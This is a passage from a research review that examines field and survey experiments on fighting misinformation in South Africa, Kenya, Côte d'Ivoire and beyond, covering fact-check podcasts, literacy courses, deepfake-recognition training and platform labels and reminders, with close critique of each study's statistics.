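The fact-checks did not lead people to say they verified stories more often, either. The overall effect was slightly negative and not significant (p = 0.28), while in the text group the frequency fell by 0.13 SD, which was borderline significant. People who received fact-checks were more likely to name Africa Check as a place to verify stories and less likely to name traditional news outlets. They may have been relying on Africa Check to do the checking for them, which is sensible but doesn't help with rumours that Africa Check never sees.

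The average effect on sharing across formats was close to zero. Only the text and empathetic groups reported sharing less, by 0.09 and 0.07 SD. Participants reported how often they shared stories they saw on social media, whether true or false, so some of the posts they held back may have been accurate.

Only the text group changed its answers about COVID-19, by 0.16 SD. They reported wearing a mask on about 0.3 more days in the past week than the control group (5.2 days) and visiting others indoors on about 0.3 fewer days (1.8 in the control group). They were also somewhat more willing to be vaccinated, but that result is less certain. Bowles and colleagues interpret this as fact-checks undoing the harm of health rumours. Oddly, the empathetic podcast had no such effect, although it did at least as well at raising discernment and doubt about conspiracy theories.

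Views of the government became slightly more favourable, by 0.06 SD, on a measure that combined trust in government, ratings of its performance and willingness to vote for the governing parties. Africa Check had often debunked wild stories about corruption, so a modest improvement is plausible. But people given placebo quizzes, who remembered much less of the fact-checks, moved by 0.10 SD, at least as much as people quizzed on the fact-checks. If people had changed their views because they absorbed the fact-checks, those quizzed on them should have moved more. Glancing at a headline may be enough to make people see a politician as less corrupt, or both numbers may be partly noise.

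### Why a short text did as well as a podcast

Before analysing the results, the researchers predicted that podcasts would beat text and that the empathetic podcast would do best. They were right only that the empathetic podcast would beat the ordinary one. The empathetic podcast's effect on discernment was 0.14 SD, close to the text group's 0.11 SD, while the other two podcasts had almost no effect.

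The time and effort each format takes probably explain a lot of this. A person can read three sentences while waiting for a taxi, but listening to six minutes of audio takes a quiet moment, and the episode competes with everything else on the phone. The text group also got the whole verdict without opening anything. In the interview with EGAP, the researchers suggest that two kinds of people benefited. Some have little time and only take in fact-checks they can read during a break, while others enjoy a longer podcast but only keep listening if the hosts sound sympathetic.

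One problem with that account is that the podcast groups also got the written summaries, so busy people could have read those and skipped the audio. For the long podcast to do worse than text alone, it must have distracted people from the summaries. Bowles and colleagues suggest that telling these participants to expect a podcast may have made the whole message feel like more work. But it isn't obvious that this would make people ignore a sentence on their screen.

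The text group recalled slightly less than the podcast groups but did as well or better on most other outcomes, so memory doesn't explain the result. Perhaps people learn a simple lesson from repeated short verdicts (many viral stories are false, and someone has checked them), but learn details of particular cases from a conversation about sources.

Chance could also explain the gap of 0.11 SD in discernment between the text and the long podcast. Probably only 350 to 400 people with quizzes about the fact-checks were left in the text group at the end, so the gap has a standard error of roughly 0.065. A gap that large isn't very unlikely even if the formats work equally well. The advantage of the empathetic podcast over the long one is statistically firmer, but the empathetic version only adds a few lines about one claim in three, which the analysis plan described as a fairly subtle change.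 That comparison is worth repeating before anyone rewrites their scripts.

For a fact-checking organisation, the safer conclusion is that a podcast did not add enough to justify its cost. Sending one sentence per claim requires no studio and almost no mobile data, and nothing in the trial suggests that it works less well than a podcast.

### Why the placebo-quiz group gained little

The placebo-quiz group got the fact-checks on the same schedule, but their quizzes gave them no reason to read the messages. Those in this group who were sent a podcast were 25 points more likely than the control group to say they listened, compared with 36 points for people quizzed on the fact-checks. The gap in memory was much larger, at 0.12 SD for the placebo-quiz group and 0.41 SD for the other. Payment seems to have affected how carefully people listened more than whether they listened. The placebo-quiz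 group did not become more doubtful of conspiracy theories.

Discernment is the exception, because the trial doesn't show that the payments made any difference to it. The published article reports little improvement in the placebo-quiz group, whose gain of 0.05 SD is not statistically significant. But the group quizzed about the fact-checks gained almost the same amount, 0.06 SD, and that estimate is significant mainly because the group was more than four times as large.

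Besides attracting attention, the quizzes may have helped people learn by making them review the fact-checks. People who took these quizzes for months also had a better idea of what the researchers hoped to find than people who took pop-culture quizzes. The 0.11 SD effect on conspiracy theories could therefore combine learning with a demand effect.

Outside a trial, people aren't paid to read fact-checks, so the result for the placebo-quiz group is the better guide to what an ordinary subscription would do for people who didn't seek it out. People who subscribe by choice, as Africa Check's real audience does, may be more attentive. Bowles and colleagues are more hopeful, because people who had been paid to engage wanted to continue afterwards. They suggest that temporary encouragement from a media campaign, a school or online influencers could replace the payments. Africa Check later tested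 the use of influencers in a separate trial.

### How well the results hold up

The 0.06 SD gain in discernment matters most for whether fact-checks teach general skills, but it is fragile. Its p-value of 0.034 comes from a one-sided test, which counts only evidence in the predicted direction and so halves the p-value. Researchers can justify this if they announce the direction in advance, and this team did say it would use one-sided tests. A two-sided test gives a p-value of 0.068, just above the usual 0.05 threshold, and a 95% confidence interval from slightly below zero to 0.13 SD.

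The researchers also changed their planned measure of discernment. According to the appendix, the four stories were originally part of an experiment on whether fact-checks made people more responsive to source cues, in which people would see the same story with or without a credible source. A technical failure meant that almost half of the batches saw only one version of a story, so the researchers dropped that analysis and, reasonably, used the stories to compare belief in true and false claims.

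The plan did not include the conspiracy theories, and the researchers disclose this in the published article. The result is statistically much stronger (p below 0.001, one-sided). When the researchers combined discernment and conspiracy theories into one index and corrected for the number of tests, the effect was 0.11 SD and clearly significant. After the same correction, the overall effect on the index combining COVID-19 with views of government was not significant, but the text group's effect remained significant.

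The timing of the analysis plan is a smaller worry. The trial's registration, *Can fact-checking podcasts combat misinformation in South Africa?* (Bowles and colleagues, 2021), dates from April 2021, six months after recruitment began. When the researchers filed the plan, 126 people had taken the final survey, but nobody had analysed their answers.

The researchers departed from their plan again by analysing people who got placebo quizzes separately, instead of grouping them with the others who got the same format. Grouping them as planned would leave the effect on discernment at about 0.06 SD and reduce the effect on conspiracy theories from 0.11 to roughly 0.09, so this choice doesn't explain the results.

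Of the 8,947 people who qualified, 49% never took the final survey. Among the 7,331 who learned their group, the loss was 38%. The control group lost 51% of its members, and the loss was about 1.5 points lower among people who got quizzes about the fact-checks, a difference that could be chance. Even a gap this small could matter because the effects are small too. The plan had proposed Lee bounds if attrition was severe. This method removes the best or the worst scorers from the group that kept more people, to see how far uneven losses could move the result. Here it would mean dropping about 3% of the people who got quizzes about the fact-checks, and removing the top 3% of bell-shaped scores lowers the average by about 0.07 SD. In that worst case, the gain in discernment would disappear and the effect on conspiracy theories would fall to about 0.04. This is unlikely, since every extra person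 who stayed would have to be among the best scorers. Bowles and colleagues instead rely on balance checks, which show that the groups still looked alike at the end.

The half of participants who dropped out had probably lost interest, so the results describe people who kept answering for six months and are weak evidence about the rest.

Most outcomes were self-reported, and all participants knew they were in a study about social media. The researchers argue that participants who wanted to please them would also have claimed to check more stories and use less social media, and participants claimed neither. That is a good reason to think the null results are honest, and it makes a large demand effect less likely. The argument is less convincing for the conspiracy theories, where the approved answer is easy to guess. The appendix adds one behavioural measure: people who received fact-checks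 sent Africa Check more requests to check a claim than the control group did, and the text group sent the most. But every delivery invited them to send requests, and the control group got no such invitation.

The sample resembles South African social media users, as far as survey data can show, but differs from the country as a whole. Few participants were over 50, because older people use social media less and cost much more to recruit. Participants also had to read English and have WhatsApp, so the trial doesn't show what a campaign in isiZulu or on community radio would achieve.

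### The missing follow-up

Each participant took the final survey after six months of messages. The researchers also ran a shorter survey after three months, but left its results out of the article because they were broadly similar. If the effects were already as large by then, most of the benefit may come early, though readers can't check this without the numbers.

The article calls the effects durable, meaning that they were present after six months of continuous messages. The survey couldn't measure whether they decayed after the messages stopped. To measure this, the researchers registered a follow-up survey of the same participants in May 2022, *Does the effect of repeated exposure to fact-checks … vary over time?* (Bowles and colleagues, 2022), planned for about nine months after the fact-checks had ended. They told EGAP that a new grant would pay for it. The registration, last updated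 in October 2022, still lists the study as ongoing and gives no results, and none appear to have been published since.

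## Literacy courses tested in Kenya and Côte d'Ivoire

Literacy courses directly teach people how to judge a story, a skill that participants in the South African trial had to work out by reading one fact-check after another. A five-day text-message course tested in Kenya in 2022 cut the misinformation that people said they would share by 28%. A four-minute video tested in Côte d'Ivoire in late 2021 had no detectable effect on what people believed or said they would share. Both results come from working papers, and neither trial observed what people actually shared. Much longer school courses in Kenya, Rwanda and Uganda had large effects, though on a test about health claims rather than online posts.

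### Kenya: a text message a day for five days

In *Emotion- versus Reasoning-Based Drivers of Misinformation Sharing*, a Stanford working paper, Athey, Cersosimo and colleagues tested three courses on about 9,000 people. The courses were based on two possible reasons why people unintentionally share misinformation. People may not recognise it, or a post may make them so angry or frightened that they share it before thinking about whether it is true. Two of the courses each addressed one of these reasons, and the third addressed both.

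The emotions course taught people to "Stop and Think" when a post made them feel fear, anger or superiority. The reasoning course taught them to spot misleading graphs, websites that imitate real news outlets, and eyewitness photos or videos that may not show what the caption claims. According to the trial's registration, *Inoculation against misinformation* (Athey 2022), the researchers condensed the material for the combined course so that it was no longer than the other two.

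Each lesson was one message of less than 1,200 characters, or about 200 words. To take an invented example that follows the course's method, a lesson on fear might describe a post claiming that someone has poisoned a town's water supply, and ask readers to notice how it makes them feel. It would then explain that people who make up such stories often want to frighten readers into forwarding them at once, and tell readers to stop and think about whether the post is true before doing anything with it. Some lessons ended with a question, and the next lesson didn't arrive until the reader answered.

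The researchers recruited English-speaking adults through Facebook advertisements that offered a free course and mobile airtime. People who finished everything and passed the attention checks earned 115 shillings, about a dollar. Facebook users in Kenya are younger, better educated and more often male than Kenyans in general. Participants could take the course by WhatsApp, the default, or by SMS.

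One comparison group got no course until after the second survey. Another got a daily reminder that misinformation is harmful but no teaching, so the researchers could see how much of any effect came from simply hearing about misinformation every day.

On average, the three courses cut intentions to share misinformation by 28% relative to no course. If, hypothetically, people without a course would share 40 of every 100 misinformation posts, people who took one would share about 29. The emotions course did better than the other two, most clearly on posts that used emotional manipulation, and it did no worse than the others on posts that used misleading reasoning. In a follow-up experiment about two months later, 88% of the average effect remained, which would be a cut of roughly 25%.

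### What a survey before and after the course can show

All participants, including those who took no course, said which posts they would share in one survey before the course and another after it. People might choose fewer posts the second time because they found those posts duller or were tired of the questions, so the researchers used the no-course group to subtract any change that would have happened anyway. The first survey also shows whether the people who stayed to the end were similar across groups at the start.

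Such a survey can't show what people do with a real post from someone they know. The Golub Capital Social Impact Lab at Stanford, which ran the trial, acknowledges this in *Slowing the Spread*, a description of its next project. It says that the evidence so far consists of users reporting a change in surveys, and that the lab will test whether the courses change behaviour on social media.

Demand effects are a bigger worry here than in South Africa. The Kenyan participants had signed up for a course on misinformation, spent five days learning that sharing it does harm, and received the link to the second survey with the last lesson. The reminder group is the best check on this, because its members heard the same message about harm without learning any skill. However, the 28% comes from the comparison with people who got nothing, so it may include some of the effect of being reminded.

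Attrition could also have made the courses look better than they were. Under the registered plan, participants who ignored a lesson's question got no further lessons, and the survey link was in the fifth. The no-course group could reach the survey without answering any lesson questions. The course groups may therefore have lost more of their careless members, who perhaps share more misinformation.

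The 28% figure also covers only misinformation posts. The registered main outcome excludes true posts, and the paper's abstract reports no result for them, so the figure doesn't measure discernment. However, the emotions course's extra advantage on emotional posts suggests that its effect was at least partly specific.

The two-month result is encouraging, but it depends on the comparison group. The researchers planned to send the combined course to the no-course group straight after the second survey. If they did, that group could no longer serve as an untaught comparison two months later, and the researchers would have needed another one.

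### Why the emotions course may have done best

Emotions are likely to matter. Tech Policy Press, summarising US research, reports that misinformation on Facebook drew more angry reactions than trustworthy news did. But naming the emotion may not be enough. In a pilot study outside Africa, *Digital Nudges Using Emotion Regulation to Reduce Online Disinformation Sharing* (2025), messages that also suggested how to manage a feeling reduced sharing more than messages about the feeling alone. Participants only imagined an angry person's reaction, so this is weak evidence, but the Kenyan emotions course also paired a warning with advice on what to do.

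The choice of outcome may also have favoured the emotions course, because the researchers measured how much people intended to share and that course taught them to pause before sharing. The reasoning course taught people to recognise misleading content, which should first change what they believe. The emotions course's single rule, "stop and think", also applies to any post, whereas knowing about misleading graphs helps only with posts that contain them.

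The combined course's weaker result doesn't show that teaching both skills is a bad idea, because the researchers had to fit two subjects into the length of one course and participants got less of each. A ten-day course with both halves at full length might do better than either alone, but the trial didn't test one.

### Côte d'Ivoire: a video and three messages about group loyalty

Côte d'Ivoire fought two civil wars that set southerners against northerners. Religion, ethnicity and party tend to follow the same north-south divide, with northerners mostly supporting the ruling party. Rumours there can be deadly. After a video claimed to show Ivorian migrants under attack in Niger, violence in Abidjan, the country's largest city, killed one person and injured many others of Nigerien origin. The video was from 2019 and showed Nigerian soldiers arresting members of the terrorist group Boko Haram.

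In *Reducing Misinformation in a Polarized Context*, Gottlieb, Adida and Moussa (2022) suspected that literacy lessons fail in polarized places because people want to feel good about their own group as well as to be accurate. The researchers therefore combined a literacy video with messages meant to weaken the desire to feel good about one's group. The National Democratic Institute, a US organisation that promotes democracy abroad, supplied the video and later summarised the trial in *Mitigating Online Misinformation and Polarization in Conflict-Sensitive Contexts* (2023).

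Interviewers recruited 2,919 people aged 18 to 30 in three districts of Abidjan between 17 November and 7 December 2021, and gave each a tablet and headphones. A random draw assigned half the participants to watch the literacy video and the other half to watch a video of similar length about saving money and opening a bank account. A separate random draw decided whether they also got one of three messages, each about five minutes long. The empathy message was a personal story of hardship, read by an actor whose surname and home village identified the speaker as a member of the other group. The norms message was part of a conversation in which members of the listener's own group described good everyday experiences with the other group. In the popularity message, a famous comedian who doesn't identify with either side credited his success to kindness and positivity.

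Two to six weeks later, 1,891 people (65%) answered an online survey, and similar shares of each group dropped out. They judged whether each of 12 news stories was true and said whether they would share it. Eight of the stories were false, and half favoured the government while the rest favoured the opposition. People judged about half of the stories correctly, no better than guessing.

The table gives each message's effect in percentage points, with 95% margins of error calculated from the published standard errors. Overall, people would have shared about 40% of the false stories, and they would have shared 18% of the false stories despite believing them to be false.

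| | Stories judged correctly | False stories they would share | False stories they would share knowingly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Literacy video | +0.3 (±1.6) | −0.2 (±3.3) | +0.2 (±2.2) |
| Empathy message | +2.1 (±2.0) | +0.7 (±4.5) | +1.3 (±3.1) |
| Norms message | −2.0 (±2.0) | −3.4 (±4.5) | −2.7 (±3.1) |
| Comedian's message | +0.6 (±2.0) | −4.7 (±4.3) | −3.2 (±2.7) |

The literacy video failed, as Gottlieb and colleagues had predicted. The empathy message led to one more correct answer for every four people. The norms message had a harmful effect of about the same size, although it was only borderline significant. The comedian made people less willing to share false stories but no better at recognising them.

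None of the three messages limited both belief in misinformation and its spread, and the norms message made people worse at judging stories. The paper's abstract therefore overstates the results in describing the messages as having "limited both".

The positive results are also fragile. The study tested four messages on two main outcomes, and neither the empathy nor the comedian result would survive a strict correction for eight tests. The analysis excluded 336 people who called themselves northerners in one survey and southerners in the other, because they might have heard a message about the wrong group. That is understandable, but people who heard the empathy message were slightly more likely to switch, so excluding switchers could distort the comparison. With everyone included, the effects of the empathy message and the comedian shrank and were only borderline significant.

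Because eight of the 12 stories were false, someone who rejected every story would get an accuracy score of 67%, well above the average. A message could therefore raise the score by making people more suspicious of everything. Gottlieb and colleagues conclude that the comedian reduced the sharing of false stories but not of true ones. Sharing fell by 1.6 points for true stories that people correctly believed, half the fall for stories they knew to be false. But the margin of error on the 1.6-point estimate is nearly 4 points, so the trial can't rule out that the comedian reduced both equally.

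### The case for motivated reasoning

Motivated reasoning here means judging news by group loyalty. A southerner who dislikes the northern-led government may accept a story about its corruption on little evidence but demand proof of a story that praises it. In the Abidjan survey, southerners were 7.4 percentage points more likely than northerners to call anti-government stories true. But the two groups didn't differ on pro-government stories, which the theory predicts northerners would be more likely to call true.

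Even the 7.4-point gap could reflect prior beliefs rather than loyalty. Someone who already believes a government is corrupt, for good or bad reasons, will find a new corruption story more plausible. That person may be reasoning honestly from past experience, and an opinion survey can't distinguish this from loyalty. Gottlieb and colleagues try to separate the two by using a message to change people's loyalty and seeing how their judgements respond.

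Suppose a false report accuses the government of stealing aid money. Loyalty pulls a southerner towards believing it and a northerner towards rejecting it. A message that weakens loyalty should make southerners more accurate about this report and northerners less accurate, so an average over both groups might show no effect. The researchers therefore divided each person's 12 stories into six where loyalty favoured the wrong answer and six where it favoured the right one. They hadn't registered this analysis in advance.

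The empathy message fits the theory fairly well. It raised the number of correct answers by 0.18 (±0.17) where loyalty favoured the wrong answer and by 0.06 (±0.17) where it favoured the right one. However, the theory predicts a fall in the second case, and the difference between the two figures could be due to chance. The norms message doesn't fit, because it lowered correct answers by almost the same amount in both cases (0.13 and 0.15). The harm came entirely from people becoming more likely to believe false stories that favoured the opposition. Gottlieb and colleagues suggest that listeners may have overcorrected by being too generous to opposition news, though they call this speculative.

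The researchers write that their results show "conclusively" that motivated reasoning is at work. That claim is too strong, partly because the messages didn't work as the theory required. Each message was supposed to make people less eager to believe flattering falsehoods by reducing hostility between the groups. The researchers measured hostility by asking how warmly people felt towards each group, how much they trusted it and how threatened they felt. No message detectably changed average hostility, so the researchers dropped their planned analysis of whether changes in hostility explained the messages' effects.

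Unsurprisingly, five minutes of audio had no detectable effect on feelings shaped by two civil wars. The measure may also be too noisy to pick up a small change, since people's hostility in the first survey only weakly predicted their hostility a few weeks later. In the measure's defense, Gottlieb and colleagues note that supporters of the two main political rivals scored as the most hostile, as one would expect.

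Some evidence suggests that the messages slightly reduced hostility among people who started out less hostile and slightly increased it among the others. The National Democratic Institute's summary lists this as a finding for all three messages, but most of these changes could easily be due to chance. The Institute also reports that the norms message lowered warmth towards the other group among people from regions historically aligned with one side. If so, hearing one's own group praise its rivals may sometimes provoke resistance, which might explain why the message backfired.

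The empathy message and the comedian may have worked in other ways. A story about someone's hardship could have made people more careful, and the comedian may have made sharing nasty rumours seem less admirable. These explanations are guesses, as the trial provides better evidence that a message can change judgement or sharing than evidence about why.

### Ten lessons in school

The longest courses in the region took place in classrooms. *Effects of the informed health choices secondary school intervention after 1 year* (Chesire, Mugisha and colleagues, 2024) combined three trials that ran in Kenya, Rwanda and Uganda between April and August 2022. In a randomly chosen half of the 244 secondary schools, a teacher with two or three days of training taught one class ten 40-minute lessons on how to judge claims about health treatments. Students learned, for example, that a treatment isn't safe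 just because many people use it, that one person's experience proves little, and that a fair comparison needs similar groups of people. *Effects of the Informed Health Choices primary school intervention* (Nsangi, Semakula and colleagues, 2020) reported an earlier trial in Uganda, which tested a course for younger children.

At the end of term, 58% of students who took the course passed an 18-question test, compared with 26% in the other schools. The adjusted gain was 33 percentage points, and it was 26 points one year later. In Rwanda, where the course worked best, *What is the effect of the Informed Health Choices secondary school intervention* reports pass rates after a year of 50.5% with the course and 19.5% without it.

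Chesire and colleagues say that students retained 88% of what they had learned. This figure compares the course students' pass rates at the two dates, adjusted for lucky guesses. The pass rate in the other schools rose slightly between those dates, so the course's advantage shrank to about 77% of its original size. The 88% from the Kenyan text-message trial is the share of the effect that remained, so the two 88% figures aren't comparable.

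The test used two questions for each of the nine concepts in the course, which gave students who had taken it an obvious advantage. To see whether students used the lessons elsewhere, the researchers asked ten randomly chosen students in each school to write down a health claim they had met in the past week and assess it. Among students who correctly described a claim and what it was based on, 62% of those who took the course judged its reliability correctly, against 42% of the others. Students who took the course were more likely to describe a claim and its basis correctly, so the two groups in this comparison may differ in other ways. Among everyone who took part in the exercise, the shares were about 23% and 12%, which is still a clear difference. However, the course made no clear difference to the reasons students gave for following a health claim, and most students in both groups relied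 on personal experience.

About 18% of students found the lessons stressful, and 26% reported some other bad effect. Half of the teachers had seen students sometimes or often rely on the false claims that the lessons used as examples. The experiments on repeating myths found little sign of this problem, but they tested adults who read short corrections. A teenager may remember an example better than the point it illustrated. By the one-year test, 27% of students had dropped out of the study, although the results hold up under pessimistic assumptions about those students.

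Evidence on older students is weaker. *Testing the fault lines*, a study of fake election content in South Africa, Kenya, Nigeria and Senegal, held focus groups with media students and suggests that literacy made them more careful about what they shared. The study did not assign students at random, and people who choose to study media may well be careful already.

### One success and one null

The choice of outcome can't explain why the Kenyan text messages worked when the Ivorian video didn't, because both trials asked what people would share. The Ivorian result is also precise enough to rule out a 28% cut, which would have been a fall of about 11 points from the baseline of 40%. The margin of error excludes any fall larger than about 3.5 points.

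The delay before the survey doesn't explain much of the difference either. The Ivorian survey came two to six weeks after the video, but the Kenyan effect had barely faded after two months. The amount of teaching was also about the same, since the five Kenyan messages of 1,200 characters each take four or five minutes to read, roughly the length of the video. But the Kenyan participants read them over five days and had to answer questions as they went. In South Africa, people remembered far more of the fact-checks when they expected a quiz, so having to respond may help.

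The content of the lessons may matter most. Gottlieb and colleagues describe the video as explaining what misinformation is and how it polarizes society, which is closer to the daily reminders in the Kenyan trial than to its courses. The Kenyan courses taught specific techniques, and the surveys then showed people posts that used them. The school test also covered exactly what the lessons had taught. In Freetown in 2024, training in spotting misleading techniques improved people's judgement across health topics, which suggests that such training can carry over at least a little. The 12 Ivorian stories were hard and had not been matched to the video. The video seemed to help slightly with the stories that two young Ivorians rated as easier, but that result could easily be chance (p = 0.16).

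Gottlieb and colleagues' own data give little support to their view that polarization is the explanation. They point to a literacy trial in India that worked for opposition supporters but not for supporters of the ruling party. If loyalty had blocked an otherwise useful lesson, the video should at least have helped with stories where loyalty favoured the right answer. On those stories it added 0.06 correct answers out of six, with a margin of error twice that size. Their view also implies that literacy lessons should work better when a second message weakens loyalty. The trial was well designed to test this, because about 560 people in the second survey had got both the video and one of the messages. But the main analysis estimates the effect of each message separately, not the effect of combining them.

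Some of the Kenyan effect may also not be real. Participants there had signed up for a course and answered the survey right after the last lesson, whereas interviewers in Abidjan had approached people at work or school, and the survey came weeks later. If demand effects and uneven attrition explain half of the 28%, the difference between the trials is much less puzzling.

These two trials differ in too many ways to settle the matter. The null result in Côte d'Ivoire also doesn't rule out a small benefit. The video's effect on accuracy could be as large as 2 points, or about 0.12 SD, which is bigger than the 0.06 SD gain in discernment from six months of fact-checks in South Africa. *Russian Disinformation in Kenya* (Arbuzova, Berlin and Olofsgård, 2026), a survey experiment with about 5,000 people, may help with the political side. It will test how different warnings about foreign influence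 change what people believe and what they would share, but it was registered in August 2026 and has no results yet.

### Training people to spot AI-generated content

No published randomized trial in an African country appears to have tested teaching people to recognise AI-generated content. Trials elsewhere show that short lessons can help. In the United States, *Designing Effective Digital Literacy Interventions for Boosting Deepfake Discernment* (2025) tested five short lessons on 1,200 people, and the best improved participants' ability to tell real images from AI-generated ones by up to 13 percentage points.

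Kamali, Gerstner and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination*, gave 32 intelligence analysts a 30-minute lesson. Their accuracy rose by 9 points, mostly because they became 14 points better at recognising real images as real, which implies a gain of only about 4 points in catching fakes. The analysts had apparently been too suspicious, and the lesson corrected this. The sample is very small and trained analysts are not typical, but the result is a useful warning to anyone designing a course that teaches only the signs of fakery.

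Being able to recognise real recordings matters in Sudan, where politicians have dismissed genuine ones as AI fakes. *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* (Mohamed, 2026) analysed comments on X from the first year of the country's civil war. In July 2023, the politician Mubarak Ardol falsely claimed that a leaked recording of him was AI-generated. Of 105 popular comments, 91% rejected his claim, most often because the recording seemed too complex for AI, with overlapping voices and background noise. This reasoning was sensible in 2023 but is poor now because AI systems have improved.

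In the other case, from March 2024, an Israeli news presenter posted an AI-generated recording of Sudan's army chief apparently planning attacks on civilians. Of 106 popular comments, 82% expressed distrust and 9% trust. Mohamed categorized the reasons commenters gave for their distrust, and found that 37% were about the presenter and only 10% mentioned AI. Some commenters accepted the recording as genuine and defended what the general seemed to say.

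Most commenters reached the right verdict because they disliked the source, which looks much like the motivated reasoning that Gottlieb and colleagues describe. The same habit would make them vulnerable to a fake posted by someone on their own side. However, the most-liked comments on a post don't represent the public, and a comment may not reveal what its writer believes.

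## Survey experiments on labels, source cues and accuracy reminders

While someone is looking at a post, a platform can show a warning label, a link to a better article or a short reminder to think about whether the post is true. In an experiment that began in February 2021, researchers tested these measures on 15,292 Facebook users in Kenya and Nigeria. A reminder lowered the share of false posts that people said they would pass on from about 47% to 44%, and warning labels made no detectable difference. In separate experiments in 2020 and 2021, reading full fact-checks reduced people's belief in the claims they covered in Nigeria and South Africa. Very few experiments have tested whether it matters who a message comes from.

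### Precise answers from people who have to look

In these survey experiments, participants see posts in a questionnaire or a chatbot and say what they believe or would share. Researchers randomly assign some of them to also see a label, a reminder or a fact-check. The method is cheap because nobody has to deliver anything for months. Airtime for everyone who finished the Kenyan and Nigerian experiment cost roughly $7,600, or about 50 cents each.

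Researchers can also make their estimates more precise by asking about some posts before the intervention and others after it, which shows how much each person tends to share anyway. In Kenya and Nigeria, adjusting for those first answers shrank the standard errors by about 20%. Since standard errors fall with the square root of the number of participants, that had the same effect as recruiting about 56% more people (1/0.8² = 1.56).

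A weakness of survey experiments is that they guarantee attention, since participants can't scroll past a post that comes with questions. If only a quarter of users on a real platform took in a reminder, a 2.3-point effect in a survey would shrink to about 0.6 points. Most survey experiments also measure the outcome within minutes, too soon to show whether the effect fades.

### Forty combinations on Facebook Messenger

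*Battling the Coronavirus 'Infodemic' Among Social Media Users in Kenya and Nigeria* (Offer-Westort, Rosenzweig and Athey, 2023) describes the largest experiment of its kind in the region. The researchers recruited 7,498 Kenyans and 7,794 Nigerians through Facebook advertisements. A chatbot on Messenger, Facebook's chat app, took them through a survey of about 20 minutes.

Each participant first saw four posts about COVID-19. Two were true and came from bodies such as the World Health Organization and the national health ministries, and two were false claims that fact-checkers had refuted. For each post, the chatbot asked whether the person wanted to share it publicly on their Timeline and whether they wanted to send it privately on Messenger. Some questions about media habits followed as a distraction, then the intervention, and then four new posts with the same two questions.

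The researchers tested two kinds of intervention. Four changed the false posts themselves:

- a label stating that third-party fact-checkers disputed the story
- a related article that corrected it
- a link to facts about COVID-19
- a true statement that no cure had been proven

Seven addressed the person before the new posts appeared:

- Facebook's ten tips for spotting false news
- Africa Check's guide to vetting information in a pandemic
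- a BBC training video
- an instruction to hide any feelings while reading
- a pledge to help call out misinformation
- a request to judge whether one unrelated headline was accurate (the accuracy reminder)
- a request to explain why they would or wouldn't share an unrelated headline

With the option of no intervention added to each list, there were 5 × 8 = 40 combinations.

### A score that counts false posts double

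Offer-Westort and colleagues summarised each person's answers in one score:

Y = −M + 0.5T

M is the number of times someone agreed to share a false post after the intervention, and T is the same count for true posts. Each runs from 0 to 4, because there were two posts of each type and two ways to share them. Someone who agreed to share everything scores −4 + 2 = −2, and someone who agreed to share only the true posts scores +2. The researchers gave false posts twice the weight because they judged that a fake cure does more harm than a true post does good.

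That is a reasonable judgement, but it gives someone who shares nothing a score of 0, while the average person without any intervention scored −0.40. An intervention that scared everyone out of sharing anything would therefore raise the average by 0.40, about six times as much as the accuracy reminder did. The score needs to be checked against its two parts, both of which the researchers report.

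### Sending more people to what seems to work

Offer-Westort and colleagues gave all 40 combinations equal odds only for the first 2,300 or so participants, whereas a conventional trial would have done so throughout. After that, a statistical model used the results so far to estimate how well each combination worked for people with given characteristics, and how uncertain each estimate was. Each new participant's chance of getting a combination then equalled the model's estimate of the probability that it was the best one for someone like them. For example, if the model put a 50% chance on Facebook's tips being best for a hypothetical 40-year-old in Lagos, that person had a 50% chance of getting the tips. The model updated after roughly every 800 people, and no combination's odds could fall below 1 in 400.

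Researchers call this adaptive assignment. Its appeal is partly ethical, since fewer people receive an intervention that does nothing or backfires. The benefit here was tiny. The average score in this stage was −0.445, and the researchers estimate that assigning people with equal odds would have given −0.456, a difference well within chance variation. Misleading early results may be the reason. After the first batch, the model assigned many more people to the BBC video and to the request for an explanation, but it had largely stopped doing so by about 3,000 participants.

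This first stage could identify promising candidates but not measure their effects reliably. Some combinations had as few as 89 people, and the best performer among many small comparisons usually owes part of its result to chance. The researchers therefore recruited 10,531 new people for a second stage and gave each at most one intervention. They tested the two leading interventions of each kind against a control group. Africa Check's guide and the BBC video were not among them, so the experiment gives no firm estimate of the effect of either kind of training.

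### Nulls for labels, a small effect for reminders

The table shows the second-stage results in percentage points, with 95% margins of error. The last two rows show results for rules that choose an intervention to suit each person.

| | False posts they would share | True posts they would share | Score (Y) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 46.6% | 67.9% | −0.40 |
| Warning label on false posts | −0.6 (±2.2) | +0.1 (±2.1) | −0.03 |
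| Related article under false posts | +0.8 (±2.2) | −1.0 (±2.1) | −0.05 |
| Accuracy reminder | −2.3 (±1.9) | +0.8 (±1.9) | +0.07 |
| Facebook's tips | −2.0 (±2.2) | +0.5 (±2.0) | +0.05 |
| Best of four interventions for each person | −2.0 (±1.9) | +0.6 (±1.8) | +0.07 |
| Reminder or tips for each person | −3.3 (±2.0) | +0.5 (±1.9) | +0.10 |

The accuracy reminder cut intentions to share false posts by 4.9% without reducing the sharing of true ones. The tips did almost as well, although their effect narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.07). These averages alone are not a good reason to prefer the reminder.

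Offer-Westort and colleagues describe the results for labels and related articles as precise null effects. That is fair for large reductions, since the margin of error excludes a cut of more than about 2.8 points, or 6% of the baseline. But it doesn't exclude a cut of 2.3 points, which the reminder achieved. The experiment therefore shows that labels do little, but only suggests that they do less than reminders.

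Someone who agrees to share a post labelled with a warning may want to pass on the warning. Such people look the same as those who want to spread the claim, both in the survey answers and in a real platform's sharing statistics. The researchers argue that spreading the claim is undesirable either way, and note that Facebook penalises people for sharing posts that fact-checkers have rated false.

The reminder's effect could be due to chance, since its p-value of 0.021 would not be significant after a strict correction for the five conditions that the researchers tested directly. Studies elsewhere make the effect more believable: Offer-Westort and colleagues cite positive results from 16 countries and a meta-analysis of 20 studies with over 20,000 participants. The effect is probably real but small. Participants with low digital literacy said they would share 10 points more of the false posts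 than other participants, men 8 points more than women, and supporters of the governing party 9 points more than non-supporters. Each of those gaps is three or four times the size of the reminder's effect.

Without any intervention, people were more willing to send a false post privately on Messenger (41.9%) than to post it on their Timeline (38.7%), while for true posts the order was reversed. The reminder cut false sharing by 2.5 percentage points on the Timeline and 1.8 on Messenger, though the Messenger effect was not quite statistically significant. People may worry more about their reputation in public, which would make reminders less effective in private chats, but the difference between the two effects is too small to show whether this is true.

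### Matching the message to the person

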